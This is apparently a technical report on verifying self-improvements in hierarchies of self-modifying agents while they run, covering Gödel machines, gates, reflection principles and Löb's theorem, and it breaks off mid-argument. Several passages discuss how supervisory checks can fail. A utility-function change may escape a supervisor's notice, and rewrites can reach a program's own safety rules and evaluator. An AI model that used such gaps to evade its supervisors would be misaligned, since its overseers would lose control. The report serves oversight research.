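# Verifying self-improvement in hierarchies of agents without stopping the system

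## What the hierarchy is and what must be verified

A hierarchy of self-modifying agents is a system of computer programs on several levels. Programs on a higher level supervise those below, and any program may rewrite itself or receive a new version from another. Each level has its own utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent tries to maximize the expected value of that number. Each level also has its own proof system, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules that the agent uses to prove statements. When a lower-level program proposes an improvement to itself, the agent above must accept or reject it, if possible on the basis of a proof, while the system keeps running. The decision must be right for the whole system, which contains other programs with different utility functions, some of which are also changing.

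*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) opens its survey of self-improving software with Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that one might program a child's mind and then educate it. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working program that kept getting better at improving itself. By 2026, engineers had at least built trees of language-model agents in which a parent creates child agents, measures their work and drafts new instructions for them.

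### Agents as programs

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, count anything a computer can execute as an agent, such as a trained model together with the code that runs it, a Python package or a container image. Any such object is a finite string of bits, which can stand for a natural number, so an agent is a number p and a proposed replacement is another number q. A gate is a procedure V that takes p and q, always finishes, and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". In practice, V might be a test suite, a reward model (a second model that scores outputs) or an automated code reviewer.

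*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) represents each program as a number and self-modification as a rule Φ that takes the number of the present program and returns the number of the next, so that x<sub>t+1</sub> = Φ(x<sub>t</sub>). Self-modification therefore moves the system from one fixed program to another, and a proof about x<sub>t</sub> does not apply to x<sub>t+1</sub> unless it also covers Φ. Yampolskiy likewise argues that a proof of safety or correctness applies only to particular source code, and that someone has to redo it when the code changes. He suspects that re-proving slightly modified code is easier than starting afresh.

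Some programs modify themselves without improving, such as computer viruses that rewrite themselves only to look different to detection software. Ordinary self-improvement tunes a program for its task, but the gains soon diminish. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler applied to its own code, which might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. Recursive self-improvement would require each version to be better than the last at producing its successor.

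*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) also distinguishes changes by the part of the agent they affect, which can be its future policy (how it acts) or its future utility function (the goals it acts for). A change to the utility function is probably harder for a supervisor to catch, because the new version may behave exactly like the old one until their goals call for different actions.

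From here on, "supervisor" means the higher-level agent that decides whether a change to a lower-level agent goes ahead, and "subordinate" means the agent that would change. "Nested" can mean that large agents consist of smaller ones, as a corporation consists of departments, or that one agent oversees others while remaining a separate program. The hierarchy here is the second kind, although results about the first are still relevant.

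### A planner and two workers

This report uses one small example throughout. A planner supervises two workers, A and B, in a facility with a total power limit of 100 kW. Each worker draws 45 kW, for a total of 90 kW. Each worker's utility function rises with its own speed and depends on nothing else, while the planner's depends on the total work the two complete. Worker A proposes an upgraded version of itself that runs faster and draws 55 kW. Worker B independently proposes an upgrade that also draws 55 kW. The planner receives both proposals while jobs are arriving and must rule on them without shutting either worker down.

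### What a proof can establish

Suppose the planner's proof system includes the usual rules of arithmetic and takes as axioms that A and B each draw 45 kW. The planner can derive that the pair draws 90 kW and so stays under the limit. Each step follows from earlier ones by a stated rule, so even a very simple program can check the derivation line by line. Proofs are appealing as a basis for supervision largely because a finished proof is routine to check, even if finding it was hard.

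A proof system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. If someone added the axiom "A draws 55 kW" without deleting "A draws 45 kW", the planner could prove both that A draws 45 kW and that it does not. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so the planner could then prove anything about any worker, including "this upgrade is safe".

Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency because a sound proof system proves only true statements. Suppose the axiom is "A draws 40 kW" but the meter reads 45 kW. The system can still be consistent, since no contradiction follows from the axiom, but it proves the false statement that the pair draws 85 kW. An agent can sometimes discover an inconsistency by reasoning alone, but discovering a false axiom about the world may require someone to check the meter.

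*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains why the choice of proof system matters so much to an agent that changes itself only when it can prove the change is good. A system that lets the agent conclude too much about its own reasoning becomes inconsistent, and the agent may then approve obviously bad changes, while a system that is too weak keeps it from approving even obviously good ones.

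Gates can fail in the same two ways. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts every real improvement. As Moser and colleagues point out, either property is trivial to get alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but neither is useful to the planner.

Separate proof systems at separate levels create a problem that a lone agent does not have. Suppose worker A submits its upgrade with a proof written in A's system. The planner can translate the proof and recheck it under its own axioms, or it can rely on a reflection principle, a statement in the planner's system that whatever A's system proves is true. The reflection principle would save much work, but it endorses everything A's system can prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an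 agent that lets a second agent act independently must affirm every judgement the second might make, rather than just one. Löb's theorem, a result of mathematical logic, limits the endorsements of this kind that a proof system can give.

The properties the planner wants to prove about the running system also come in two forms. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the total draw never exceeds 100 kW. A single reading of 101 kW permanently refutes it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every job a customer submits is eventually finished. No finite period of observation can refute it, because an unfinished job may still finish later. The two kinds of property can conflict. Switching off both workers keeps the draw at zero, which satisfies the power limit, but then no job ever finishes.

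### Two senses of "halting"

Verifying a change "without halting the system" means verifying it without pausing the system, so the workers keep taking jobs while the planner deliberates. Yampolskiy lists whether a self-improving system could be paused at all as a separate question that researchers still had to investigate. He hoped that a system could improve up to a certain level, stop, and wait for instructions.

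Pausing is the easy way to keep an unchecked program from acting. Gumbau Mezquita calls operation "stalled" if the system stops after each change and waits for a verdict, and "unstalled" if the new version starts producing outputs before the check is complete. Because checking takes time, unstalled operation always lets an uncertified program act on the world for a while. These definitions don't cover a third option, in which the old version keeps working while the supervisor examines the new one, and the new one starts only after acceptance. The system then keeps running without using an unchecked program, but improvements are delayed and the surroundings may change before the verdict arrives. The hierarchy needs an arrangement of this kind to verify changes without pausing.

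In the theory of computation, "halting" means something else. A program halts on an input if it finishes and returns an answer. Consider a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it halts, because nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that no such number exists. If the program were still running after a year, we still would not know whether it would ever halt.

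A worker that never halts in this sense may be working correctly, since a program that serves jobs should run for as long as jobs arrive. The planner's gate, however, must halt to deliver its verdict. It therefore has to decide in finite time about programs that may run forever, and the limits that Moser and colleagues prove for automatic gates arise from that mismatch. The mismatch would remain even if the planner paused the whole facility and examined the upgrade's code at leisure.

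### Four questions about one change

"Is this upgrade an improvement?" is too coarse a question for a hierarchy. It contains at least four:

1. Is the change good for the subordinate, by the subordinate's own utility function?
2. Is it good by the supervisor's utility function?
3. Does it keep the system properties, meaning the properties of all levels running together, such as the limit on total power?
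4. Can the supervisor install it while everything runs?

It may be hard to settle whether a change benefits the subordinate. Yampolskiy doubts that any change is strictly an improvement, since a gain in one respect usually brings a loss in another. For example, there is no obvious way to rank a program that is better at chess against one that is better at poker. A utility function settles the ranking by stipulation, putting both programs on one scale. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber describes in *Goedel Machines*, is a design for a single agent that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite scores higher on such a scale.

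However, this scale applies to only one agent. Moser and colleagues define improvement through a score J, so that q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). With a utility function at each level, there are several scores, and they can conflict. Worker A's score is used to compare two versions of A, while the planner's is used to compare two states of the facility and so also depends on what B is running. The same replacement of A might raise the planner's score on one day and lower it on another, so a gate that is sound for A's score may be unsound for the planner's.

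Agreement between a subordinate and its supervisor would still not guarantee that a change is acceptable for the whole system. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) considers a related case in which an agent belongs to a group and itself consists of subagents. A subagent can fit its parent's objectives and still conflict with the group's. In the hierarchy, the corresponding risk is that the worker and the planner both score a change highly, but it breaks a requirement that neither utility function includes.

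System properties also need a different kind of evidence from the local proofs that a worker can usually supply. A local proof shows that a change is good or safe for one agent or level under stated assumptions about the rest. Engineers often write such assumptions into a contract, which states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Under its present contract, worker A might assume that 45 kW is always available to it and guarantee that it never draws more. Both workers receive an upgrade at the same time because the question is whether local proofs for A and B combine into a proof about the pair.

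The planner accepts a program based on facts that held when the check began, but those facts may have changed by the time the program is installed and starts work, perhaps taking over half-finished jobs from its predecessor. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that developers must revisit the affected proofs and repeat the tests of oversight when a revision changes the properties or assumptions behind a formal result. In a system that never pauses, the revision that affects a proof may come from a different agent.

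Existing systems already treat some of these questions separately. *ETAS* (2026) presents a programming language for agent systems in which an agent's harness, the software that turns a language model's output into actions, can be revised. A revision can change the prompts, the choice of tools and the processing of results, but not the supervisor's contracts, which fix the types of input and output, the effects the harness may have on the outside world, and the connections it may use. Before a revision runs, a check must prove that it complies with those contracts. Benchmarks then measure whether it does the task any better, which the proof does not cover.

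### The nearest published treatments

There seems to be no published theory of the whole arrangement. Kulveit writes in *Hierarchical Agency* that, as far as he knows, there is no good mathematical formalism even for agents composed of agents. He wants one that allows different levels to have different beliefs and to have goals about other levels, such as a corporation's aim of making its employees more loyal. He compares this to the state of knowledge about conflict and cooperation before game theory, when generals and card players knew a good deal about the subject but had no common mathematics for it. A reviewer of his post illustrates one obstacle with a toy model. Two players each flip a fair coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Given suitable beliefs about the opponent, each player's choice makes sense as the pursuit of a goal, but no single goal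 accounts for what the pair does together.

The closest theoretical work is Gumbau Mezquita's preprint. He defines a supervisory tower as a sequence of systems in which each verifies a safety property of the one below, and the supervisors also modify themselves. He concludes that no finite tower can give an algorithmic guarantee that the bottom system stays safe, because the top supervisor has nobody above it and its own future correctness is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers the question correctly for every possible program. The concern about the top level is fair and predates the preprint. Yampolskiy credits Hugo de Garis with the observation that no higher module judges the structures at the top of a self-improving system. But the proof does not support so strong a conclusion. The lack of an algorithm that works for all supervisors does not prevent someone from proving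 a particular supervisor correct, especially if it may change only in restricted ways. The tower also has the same safety property at every level, whereas each level of the hierarchy has its own utility function and proof system, and the tower has no siblings like A and B whose changes might interfere with each other.

Among working systems, the closest match is *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), built at Amazon. L3M runs a tree of agents and is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs about code. A parent agent can read its children's records, compare variants of those children, and draft new versions of the instructions they share, which a human then reviews and publishes. Several of the proofs concern the tree. They show that when a parent creates a child, the child's permissions never exceed the parent's, and that a bound set at the root limits what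 all the agents beneath it can spend. These are system properties of the same general kind as the power limit. Eisenach and colleagues note that the spending proof covers one batch of loans at a time and that the permissions proof stops where a human issues new permissions. None of the proofs shows that a new version of a child is better than the old one, and Eisenach and colleagues report no measured gain from using the system in this way.

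An answer for the complete hierarchy therefore has to combine results on its parts: how a program can prove things about its own rewrites, when one proof system can trust another, what a gate can decide, what happens when utility functions conflict, when local proofs can be combined, and how to replace code while it is running.

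## How a Gödel machine checks a rewrite while it runs

The Gödel machine alternates between its ordinary tasks and a search for proofs about its own code, so it can check a rewrite without stopping. Schmidhuber published the first version of the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and revised the paper until 2006. If worker A in the power example were a Gödel machine, it would keep serving jobs while another part of its program searched for a proof that a faster version of A was worth installing.

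### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine runs in cycles numbered from 1 to T, where T may be unknown. The contents of its memory at cycle t form a single string of bits, the state s(t). A fixed hardware rule computes the next state from s(t) and the state of the environment, Env(t). Named parts of the string hold the current cycle number (*time*), the input (*x*), the output (*y*) and the software (*p*).

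The initial software p(1) contains a problem solver, e(1), and a proof searcher. The solver interacts with the environment and can use any existing method, even a mediocre one. The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a proof and a program called *switchprog* that would rewrite p. A switchprog might change a single number or replace all of p, including the proof searcher.

The utility function typically has the form

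u(s, Env) = E<sub>μ</sub>[r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here r(t) is the reward at cycle t, and E<sub>μ</sub> is the expected value under a probability distribution μ for the environment's behaviour, given the present states. The sum runs from the current cycle to the end of the machine's life. The formula also accounts for the resources used by computation, including the proof search.

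Every proof starts from axioms, which p(1) contains in coded form. They fall into six groups:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the state | The instruction pointer rises by 1 unless the program jumps |
| Reward | The cost of computing and acting, and the value of inputs | Total reward rises by 3 when two particular input bits are both 1 |
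| Environment | Which inputs can follow which outputs | Inputs follow an unknown distribution from a known set |
| Uncertainty and strings | The usual rules of arithmetic, probability and string handling | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at cycle 1, including p(1) | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The function u | The formula above |

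The initial-state axioms can describe the program without containing a complete copy of it, which is impossible because the program would then be longer than itself. Schmidhuber points out that some programs can print their own source code, so the machine needs only a method for reconstructing its initial state. That method can be much shorter than the state.

### How it searches for proofs

The searcher runs *proof techniques*, programs that write proofs, rather than listing all proofs from the shortest upwards, because a short program can sometimes write a very long proof. A technique can extend the proof only through special instructions. *get-axiom* appends an axiom, and *apply-rule* applies an inference rule to two earlier theorems and appends the result. If the rule does not fit those theorems, the machine interrupts the technique, so no invalid step enters the proof and the finished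 proof needs no separate check. *delete-theorem* frees memory, and *set-switchprog* selects the candidate rewrite. The other two instructions, *check* and *state2theorem*, connect the proof to the running machine.

The search proceeds in phases. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which falls as the technique gets longer. In phase i, the searcher takes each technique for which P(w) is at least 2<sup>−i</sup>, runs it for at most 2<sup>i</sup>P(w) steps, and then undoes its changes to temporary memory. It may run the same technique again in later phases, with more time. A later run can also produce a different proof if the technique reads inputs that have changed since.

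Schmidhuber shows that if some technique can produce the proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most a constant times f, but the constant is about 1/P(w), which can be very large. Suppose the programming language has 8 instructions and the technique consists of 10 of them, so that P(w) = 8<sup>−10</sup>, or about one in a billion. If the technique needs 1,000 steps, the searcher may take about 2.2 trillion steps to finish running it. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would need up to 37 minutes. For a technique of 15 instructions, it might need more than two years.

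A Gödel machine can do useful work while it searches for a proof. Marcus Hutter's AIXI(t,l), an earlier design that also relies on proofs, examines all proofs up to a chosen length L before it takes its first action, which takes time proportional to L·2<sup>L</sup>. A Gödel machine could use AIXI(t,l) as its initial solver. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof could then show that the machine would earn more reward by abandoning AIXI(t,l)'s preparations and pressing the lever.

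### The target theorem

The searcher is looking for a proof of a statement of one particular form, the target theorem:

u[s(t<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ (switchbit(t<sub>1</sub>) = 1), Env(t<sub>1</sub>)] > u[s(t<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ (switchbit(t<sub>1</sub>) = 0), Env(t<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *switchbit* is a single bit of the state, initially 0, and t<sub>1</sub> is a particular cycle. The symbol ⊕ sets the bit to the stated value and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The left side is the expected reward from t<sub>1</sub> onwards if switchprog takes over, and the right side is the expected reward over the same period if p continues unchanged. In that case p keeps searching for proofs, so the right side also includes the reward from any better rewrite that the search would find and install later.

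Suppose worker A has ten hours left to run and completes 100 units of work per hour. An upgrade would raise this to 120, but installing it would stop work for half an hour. If the search would find nothing else, switching gives 9.5 × 120 = 1,140 units and continuing gives 1,000, so the target theorem is true.

Suppose that one more hour of search would find an upgrade that completes 150 units per hour and takes just as long to install. If A waits for it, A completes 100 units during the search and 8.5 × 150 = 1,275 after the installation, or 1,375 in total. If A switches now and searches afterwards, it has to install two upgrades. It completes 120 units during the search and 8 × 150 = 1,200 after the second installation, or 1,320 in total. The target theorem is now false, even though the available upgrade is better than the present program.

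Proving the theorem therefore seems to require a limit on everything the search might still find, which would often be very hard to establish. Schmidhuber points out that the machine only has to prove which side is larger, without calculating either. His example is a rewrite that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. If the rewrite takes a negligible share of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove worthwhile, presumably because the faster machine could find whatever the slower one would have, only sooner. This argument is much harder to apply to a rewrite that changes what the searcher can find.

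Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine changes itself once it can prove the change will not make things worse. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should leave now. It can then make a small change to its evening plans and work out the details on the way.

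### Switching at a future moment

The machine proves a theorem about t<sub>1</sub>, a cycle that should still lie in the future when the proof is finished. A theorem about the state in which the search began would be out of date by then.

Suppose A's searcher proves a target theorem for t<sub>1</sub> = 1,000,500 at cycle 1,000,000. The instruction check() first tests whether the last theorem in the proof has the right form. A small built-in routine then tests whether there is still time to set switchbit to 1 before t<sub>1</sub>. If so, check() sets the bit, reads the clock until t<sub>1</sub> has passed, and transfers control to switchprog. If setting the bit would take 600 cycles, check() exits without doing anything, and the searcher needs a theorem about a later cycle. The machine has no other way to set switchbit or start switchprog.

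The old program remains in control until the switch, and the new one never runs on trial. The search still slows the old program down because they share one processor. One of the simplest rewrites that Schmidhuber mentions changes only how the search and the old program divide the processor's time.

The machine keeps running while it verifies a rewrite, but it may still have to pause to install it. If switchprog takes an hour to rewrite everything, the hour counts as lost reward on the left side of the inequality, and the machine may still prove that the change is worthwhile. An operator who can't accept an hour's interruption would have to write that limit into the utility function.

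### Reading a state that changes

A proof about the machine's future also needs facts about its current state. The machine could derive these from its initial state and all its inputs, but reading them from memory is often faster. The instruction *state2theorem* reads a section of memory and appends a theorem stating which bits it held at a given cycle. The theorem needs no further proof because the computation has already shown it to be true. The machine can also use this instruction to establish a program's output by running the program, which is sometimes the fastest method.

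The machine's state can change while it is being read. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine calls the instruction state2theorem at cycle 7,770,000, but the resulting theorem is labeled 7,775,555 because the preliminary checks and reading the clock take 5,555 cycles. The instruction pointer, which marks the machine's place in its program, changes many times in that period because running the routine moves it. To avoid false theorems, state2theorem first applies a fixed test of whether the chosen bits might change during the reading, and does nothing if they might.

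The hardware could partly solve this problem by storing copies of fast-changing values at regular intervals, or the machine could analyse its own code to deduce where the pointer must have been. Schmidhuber accepts that some values may be impossible to read or deduce, so even a machine with complete access to its own memory may not know its full state.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's main result is that, if the utility function u can be formalised and the axiom system is consistent, every rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem is "globally optimal". By this he means that running the current switchprog, the program that carries out the rewrite, has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one later.

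In the proof, the machine has two options at t<sub>1</sub>: run the present switchprog or keep searching. The second option includes every switchprog the search could later produce, perhaps infinitely many. If waiting for one of them were better, the inequality would be false, and a consistent system could not prove it. Therefore, if the machine has proved the inequality, switching is better than waiting.

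The last step needs soundness as well as consistency. If an axiom overstates the speed of A's upgrade, a consistent system can still prove a target theorem for a rewrite that makes A slower. The theorem therefore also requires a correct description of the hardware and the environment. Schmidhuber admits that physical hardware makes errors and suggests a probabilistic version of the machine, in which theorems about the hardware hold only with some probability.

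A rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to what the machine's own future search would find. A machine that searches poorly can therefore make a mediocre rewrite that counts as globally optimal, because it would never have found a better one. The machine also has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove to be one.

### Why the meta-levels collapse

In section 4.3 of the paper, Schmidhuber claims that a Gödel machine doesn't need a second program to judge changes to its method of improvement, a third to judge the second, and so on, because all these "meta-levels" collapse into one. The left side of the target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life after the switch, including every rewrite that the new program will make. A proof that the switch is good therefore also proves that its effects on later rewrites are good on balance.

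The same reasoning addresses the objection that a machine could replace its utility function with one that gives huge rewards for nothing. The machine evaluates the change by its present function, under which imaginary rewards are worthless, so it can switch only if it proves that switching is better by that function.

Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm tested changes by running them. It let a learning program change how it learned, and periodically undid changes that had not led to a lasting acceleration of reward. A harmful change could run until the next review. The Gödel machine would rule out such a change beforehand, but only by proving something about all the later behaviour of a program that can rewrite itself. Collapsing the levels of verification into one removes the need for a hierarchy of verifiers, but the check then depends entirely on that one proof.

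### What researchers have built

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, tried to turn the design into working software. By 2011, he and Schmidhuber had a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) that could run the self-referential code they needed. *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang and Goertzel, 2012) includes a chapter by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber on progress towards an actual implementation. The implementation was still "ongoing work" in October 2013, when Steunebrink gave the interview in Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*.

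Steunebrink's system, Sleight, is a compiler and virtual machine for code that can inspect and change itself while running. He planned to use it for a Gödel machine with three parts: a solver, a searcher, and a scheduler that divides time between them. The searcher would be able to rewrite all three. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, so one process can inspect another at almost any moment. On a desktop computer of the time, this gave about 50 million opportunities to interrupt per second.

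By default, Sleight interrupts a process while another inspects it, so its state doesn't change during the inspection. This avoids the problem that state2theorem has with changing values, but the process stays paused until the inspection ends. Sleight can also resume the process immediately and let the inspecting process observe the changes in its state. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that automated reasoning techniques usually assume that the data stay fixed during the reasoning. That assumption fails when a machine inspects its own prover while the prover is running, and he described the area as uncharted territory.

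In theory, a program that can redefine the rules by which it runs needs an interpreter above it, which needs another above that, and so on up an infinite "reflective tower". Sleight avoids this with what Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow", which has a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. To go up a level, Sleight takes a state off the stack and runs the interpreter from there.

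Steunebrink considered inspection at any time a solved problem, but the proofs were unfinished. He was still encoding Sleight's operating rules so that a program running on Sleight could use them, and he mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also warned that an agent that modifies itself in place may have "no way back" if it disables itself. It can modify a copy instead, but a flawed and powerful copy may be impossible to stop.

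No complete Gödel machine seems to exist yet. Later systems that borrow the name, such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, replace the proofs with measurements because such proofs are nearly impossible to implement in practice, according to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision of a Gödel Machine*.

### A version that works in stages

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recast the machine as a repeated loop in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. At each stage, a program simulates itself for a limited number of steps and records what happens. An evaluator turns the record into a verdict, and a modifier uses the verdict to write the program for the next stage. To get a Gödel machine, they choose an evaluator that accepts only if the record contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose t<sub>1</sub> has not passed. The modifier is a version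 of Schmidhuber's proof searcher, and it leaves the program unchanged if it finds no proof in the time allowed.

A Gödel machine switches to new code in the middle of a run, while the loop switches only between stages. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the two designs by their rewrites. They call two systems rewrite-equivalent if they start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and behave identically towards the environment between rewrites. They prove that the two designs are rewrite-equivalent and conclude that the Global Optimality Theorem also applies to the loop. However, they write that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality". The two statements might be compatible if the second is about programs that rely on limited simulations instead of proofs, but the preprint states it without that restriction.

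The equivalence would also be awkward in a live system. If t<sub>1</sub> falls in the middle of a stage, the loop discards everything it simulated after t<sub>1</sub> and starts the new program from the state at t<sub>1</sub>. If A had sent results to customers after t<sub>1</sub>, it could not take them back, so it would have to hold its output until the end of each stage or make the stages very short.

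Their procedure for replacing the kernel is more useful for a running system. The kernel is the part of the program that carries out the modifications. The program first stores the new kernel as inactive data. It then changes a pointer so that the next stage starts in the new kernel, and only afterwards overwrites the old one. The running code never has to overwrite itself, and every intermediate version works.

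### When the prover and the rewritten agent are separate

Schmidhuber's theorem is about one machine. The analysis below extends his definitions to the planner and its two workers, and this extension is not a published result.

Suppose all three are Gödel machines, each with its own utility function and axioms. Worker A proves a target theorem for its 55 kW upgrade, with t<sub>1</sub> at noon. If A's axioms are true, the upgrade will increase A's total output over the rest of its life. But A's utility function u<sub>A</sub> depends only on A's speed, so the planner can't conclude anything from the theorem about the two workers' total work or whether they will stay within the 100 kW limit.

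The planner could try to prove a different target theorem, with its own utility function u<sub>P</sub> on both sides and A's switchbit in place of its own, but A's proof may help little. Even the lines in that proof about A's speed may rest on axioms that the planner does not have, such as an assumption that enough power is always available, in which case the planner would have to re-prove them or adopt a reflection principle for A's system.

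The proof of global optimality also relies on a Gödel machine having only one switchbit. Every rewrite has to pass through the same check(), so "keep searching" covers all the alternatives. In the facility, B has a switchbit too, and A treats B as part of its environment. A's environment axioms might state that B draws 45 kW. That is true when A completes its proof in the morning, but B installs its own upgrade at 11:59. When A switches at noon, the total draw reaches 110 kW.

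A's check() would not detect a change in B, because it tests only the form of the theorem and the time. Those tests are enough in a single machine with correct axioms, because the proof already covers anything the machine might do to itself before t<sub>1</sub>. In the facility, someone would have to recheck just before noon that B still draws 45 kW, prevent B from changing until then, or give A an axiom that holds for every version of B the planner might accept.

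Reading the state also becomes harder, because the planner has to read A's memory over a connection while A keeps working. The planner can reason about a fixed snapshot, but a theorem about the snapshot only describes A's past state. To predict A's state at noon, the planner also needs to know A's code and the jobs that will arrive. The two machines may have different clocks, so they must agree on which moment the theorem's t<sub>1</sub> refers to.

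The meta-levels don't collapse either. A's proof may cover all the rewrites that A will make later, but whether those rewrites go ahead now depends on the planner, which can rewrite its own gate. A and the planner would each need axioms about the other's future versions. Each can collapse its own meta-levels, but the two machines still have different standards.

Treating the whole facility as one Gödel machine would restore the premises. Its software p would consist of all three programs, with u<sub>P</sub> as the only utility function, one set of axioms and one check(). The Global Optimality Theorem would apply again if the axioms were correct. But the workers' utility functions would become ordinary code that the search could delete, and a single searcher would have to prove claims about everything in the facility. Search time rises so quickly with the length of a proof technique that finding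 these proofs would probably be hopeless for a facility of any significant size.

A single machine would also put the gate inside the program it is supposed to control. Zhang and colleagues prove that a sequence of rewrites can reach any part of such a program, including its safety rules and the evaluator that enforces them. They conclude that only a boundary outside the program can protect a rule unconditionally. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything, so it does not show that a machine with a strict evaluator would ever make such a rewrite. The result is still a good reason to keep the planner separate, since A cannot rewrite a gate to which it has no write access, though the planner can still rewrite its own gate.

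## When one level can trust another level's proofs

The planner can check a finished proof from worker A line by line, or it can authorise A to act on whatever A proves in future, without seeing the proofs. Checking works between any two levels that accept the same axioms. Delegation requires a reflection principle for A's system, and mathematical logic restricts which proof systems can supply one.

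### Re-checking a finished proof

Suppose A submits a proof that its new scheduler never requests more than 55 kW. The planner checks that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. If the proof passes and the planner accepts A's axioms, it can use the theorem as if it had found the proof itself. A's reliability doesn't matter, because an invalid proof fails at some line. If the planner lacks one of the axioms, it must prove that axiom, adopt it or reject the proof.

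In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) builds a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs). Each level can change the rules by which the level below it runs, but only with a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, here meaning that it adds new behaviour without disturbing the old. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks the proof before the change takes effect. In one example, a program gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate that controls changes allows this one but blocks one that would double every numeric result. The gate's policy can also change, but only through the gate one level up.

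All levels of the tower use the same kind of kernel, which checks only finished proofs, so the tower avoids the problem of trust between proof systems. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy, so a language model can propose the changes and write the proofs. But a conservative extension isn't necessarily an improvement, so the planner would need a different policy to judge whether A's upgrade was worth having.

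Re-checking can also be wasteful or impossible. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Nik Weaver imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own proof system. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement the machine is waiting to act on. The machine can't infer from this report that the statement is true, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. In a second case, the machine has a short proof that a proof of the statement exists, but the proof itself is too long for the machine ever to check.

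The planner also cannot check proofs that A has not yet written. If A makes a thousand scheduling decisions per second and the planner has to approve each one, A can work only as fast as the planner can approve its decisions.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard proof system for the natural numbers. Programs and proofs are finite strings that numbers can encode, so PA can also express statements about what a program does or what a proof system proves.

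Let T be any proof system that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list. Prov(φ) is the statement, in T's own language, that T proves φ, so "not Prov(0 = 1)" means that T is consistent. If T is consistent, T does not prove that it is (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem).

Löb's theorem is more general. It states that if T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ. The formula Prov(φ) → φ means only that φ is true if T proves it. Yet T can prove this formula only when it already proves φ, and then the formula adds nothing.

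The proof needs three facts about T:

- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(φ), because T can verify a finished proof by calculation.
- (b) T proves that Prov(φ → χ) and Prov(φ) together imply Prov(χ).
- (c) T proves Prov(φ) → Prov(Prov(φ)), which is fact (a) stated inside T.

Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences also supplies a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (Prov(L) → φ). Suppose T proves Prov(φ) → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines:

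1. L → (Prov(L) → φ), by the construction of L.
2. Prov(L → (Prov(L) → φ)), from line 1 by (a).
3. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(φ)), from line 3 by (b).
5. Prov(L) → Prov(φ), from line 4 by (c).
6. Prov(L) → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, from line 6 by the construction of L.
8. Prov(L), from line 7 by (a).
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

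Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. "Not Prov(0 = 1)" is equivalent to Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. Löb's theorem also has constructive uses, such as in agents that cooperate by proving things about each other.

### The Löbian obstacle

In a 2013 manuscript on "tiling agents", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. A design tiles if an agent of that design can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

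Suppose agent M<sub>1</sub> reasons in T and takes an action a only after proving Safe(a), the statement that a is safe. It considers building M<sub>2</sub>, which would also reason in T and follow the same rule.

1. M<sub>1</sub> reads M<sub>2</sub>'s code and proves that, for every action a, if M<sub>2</sub> takes a, then Prov(Safe(a)).
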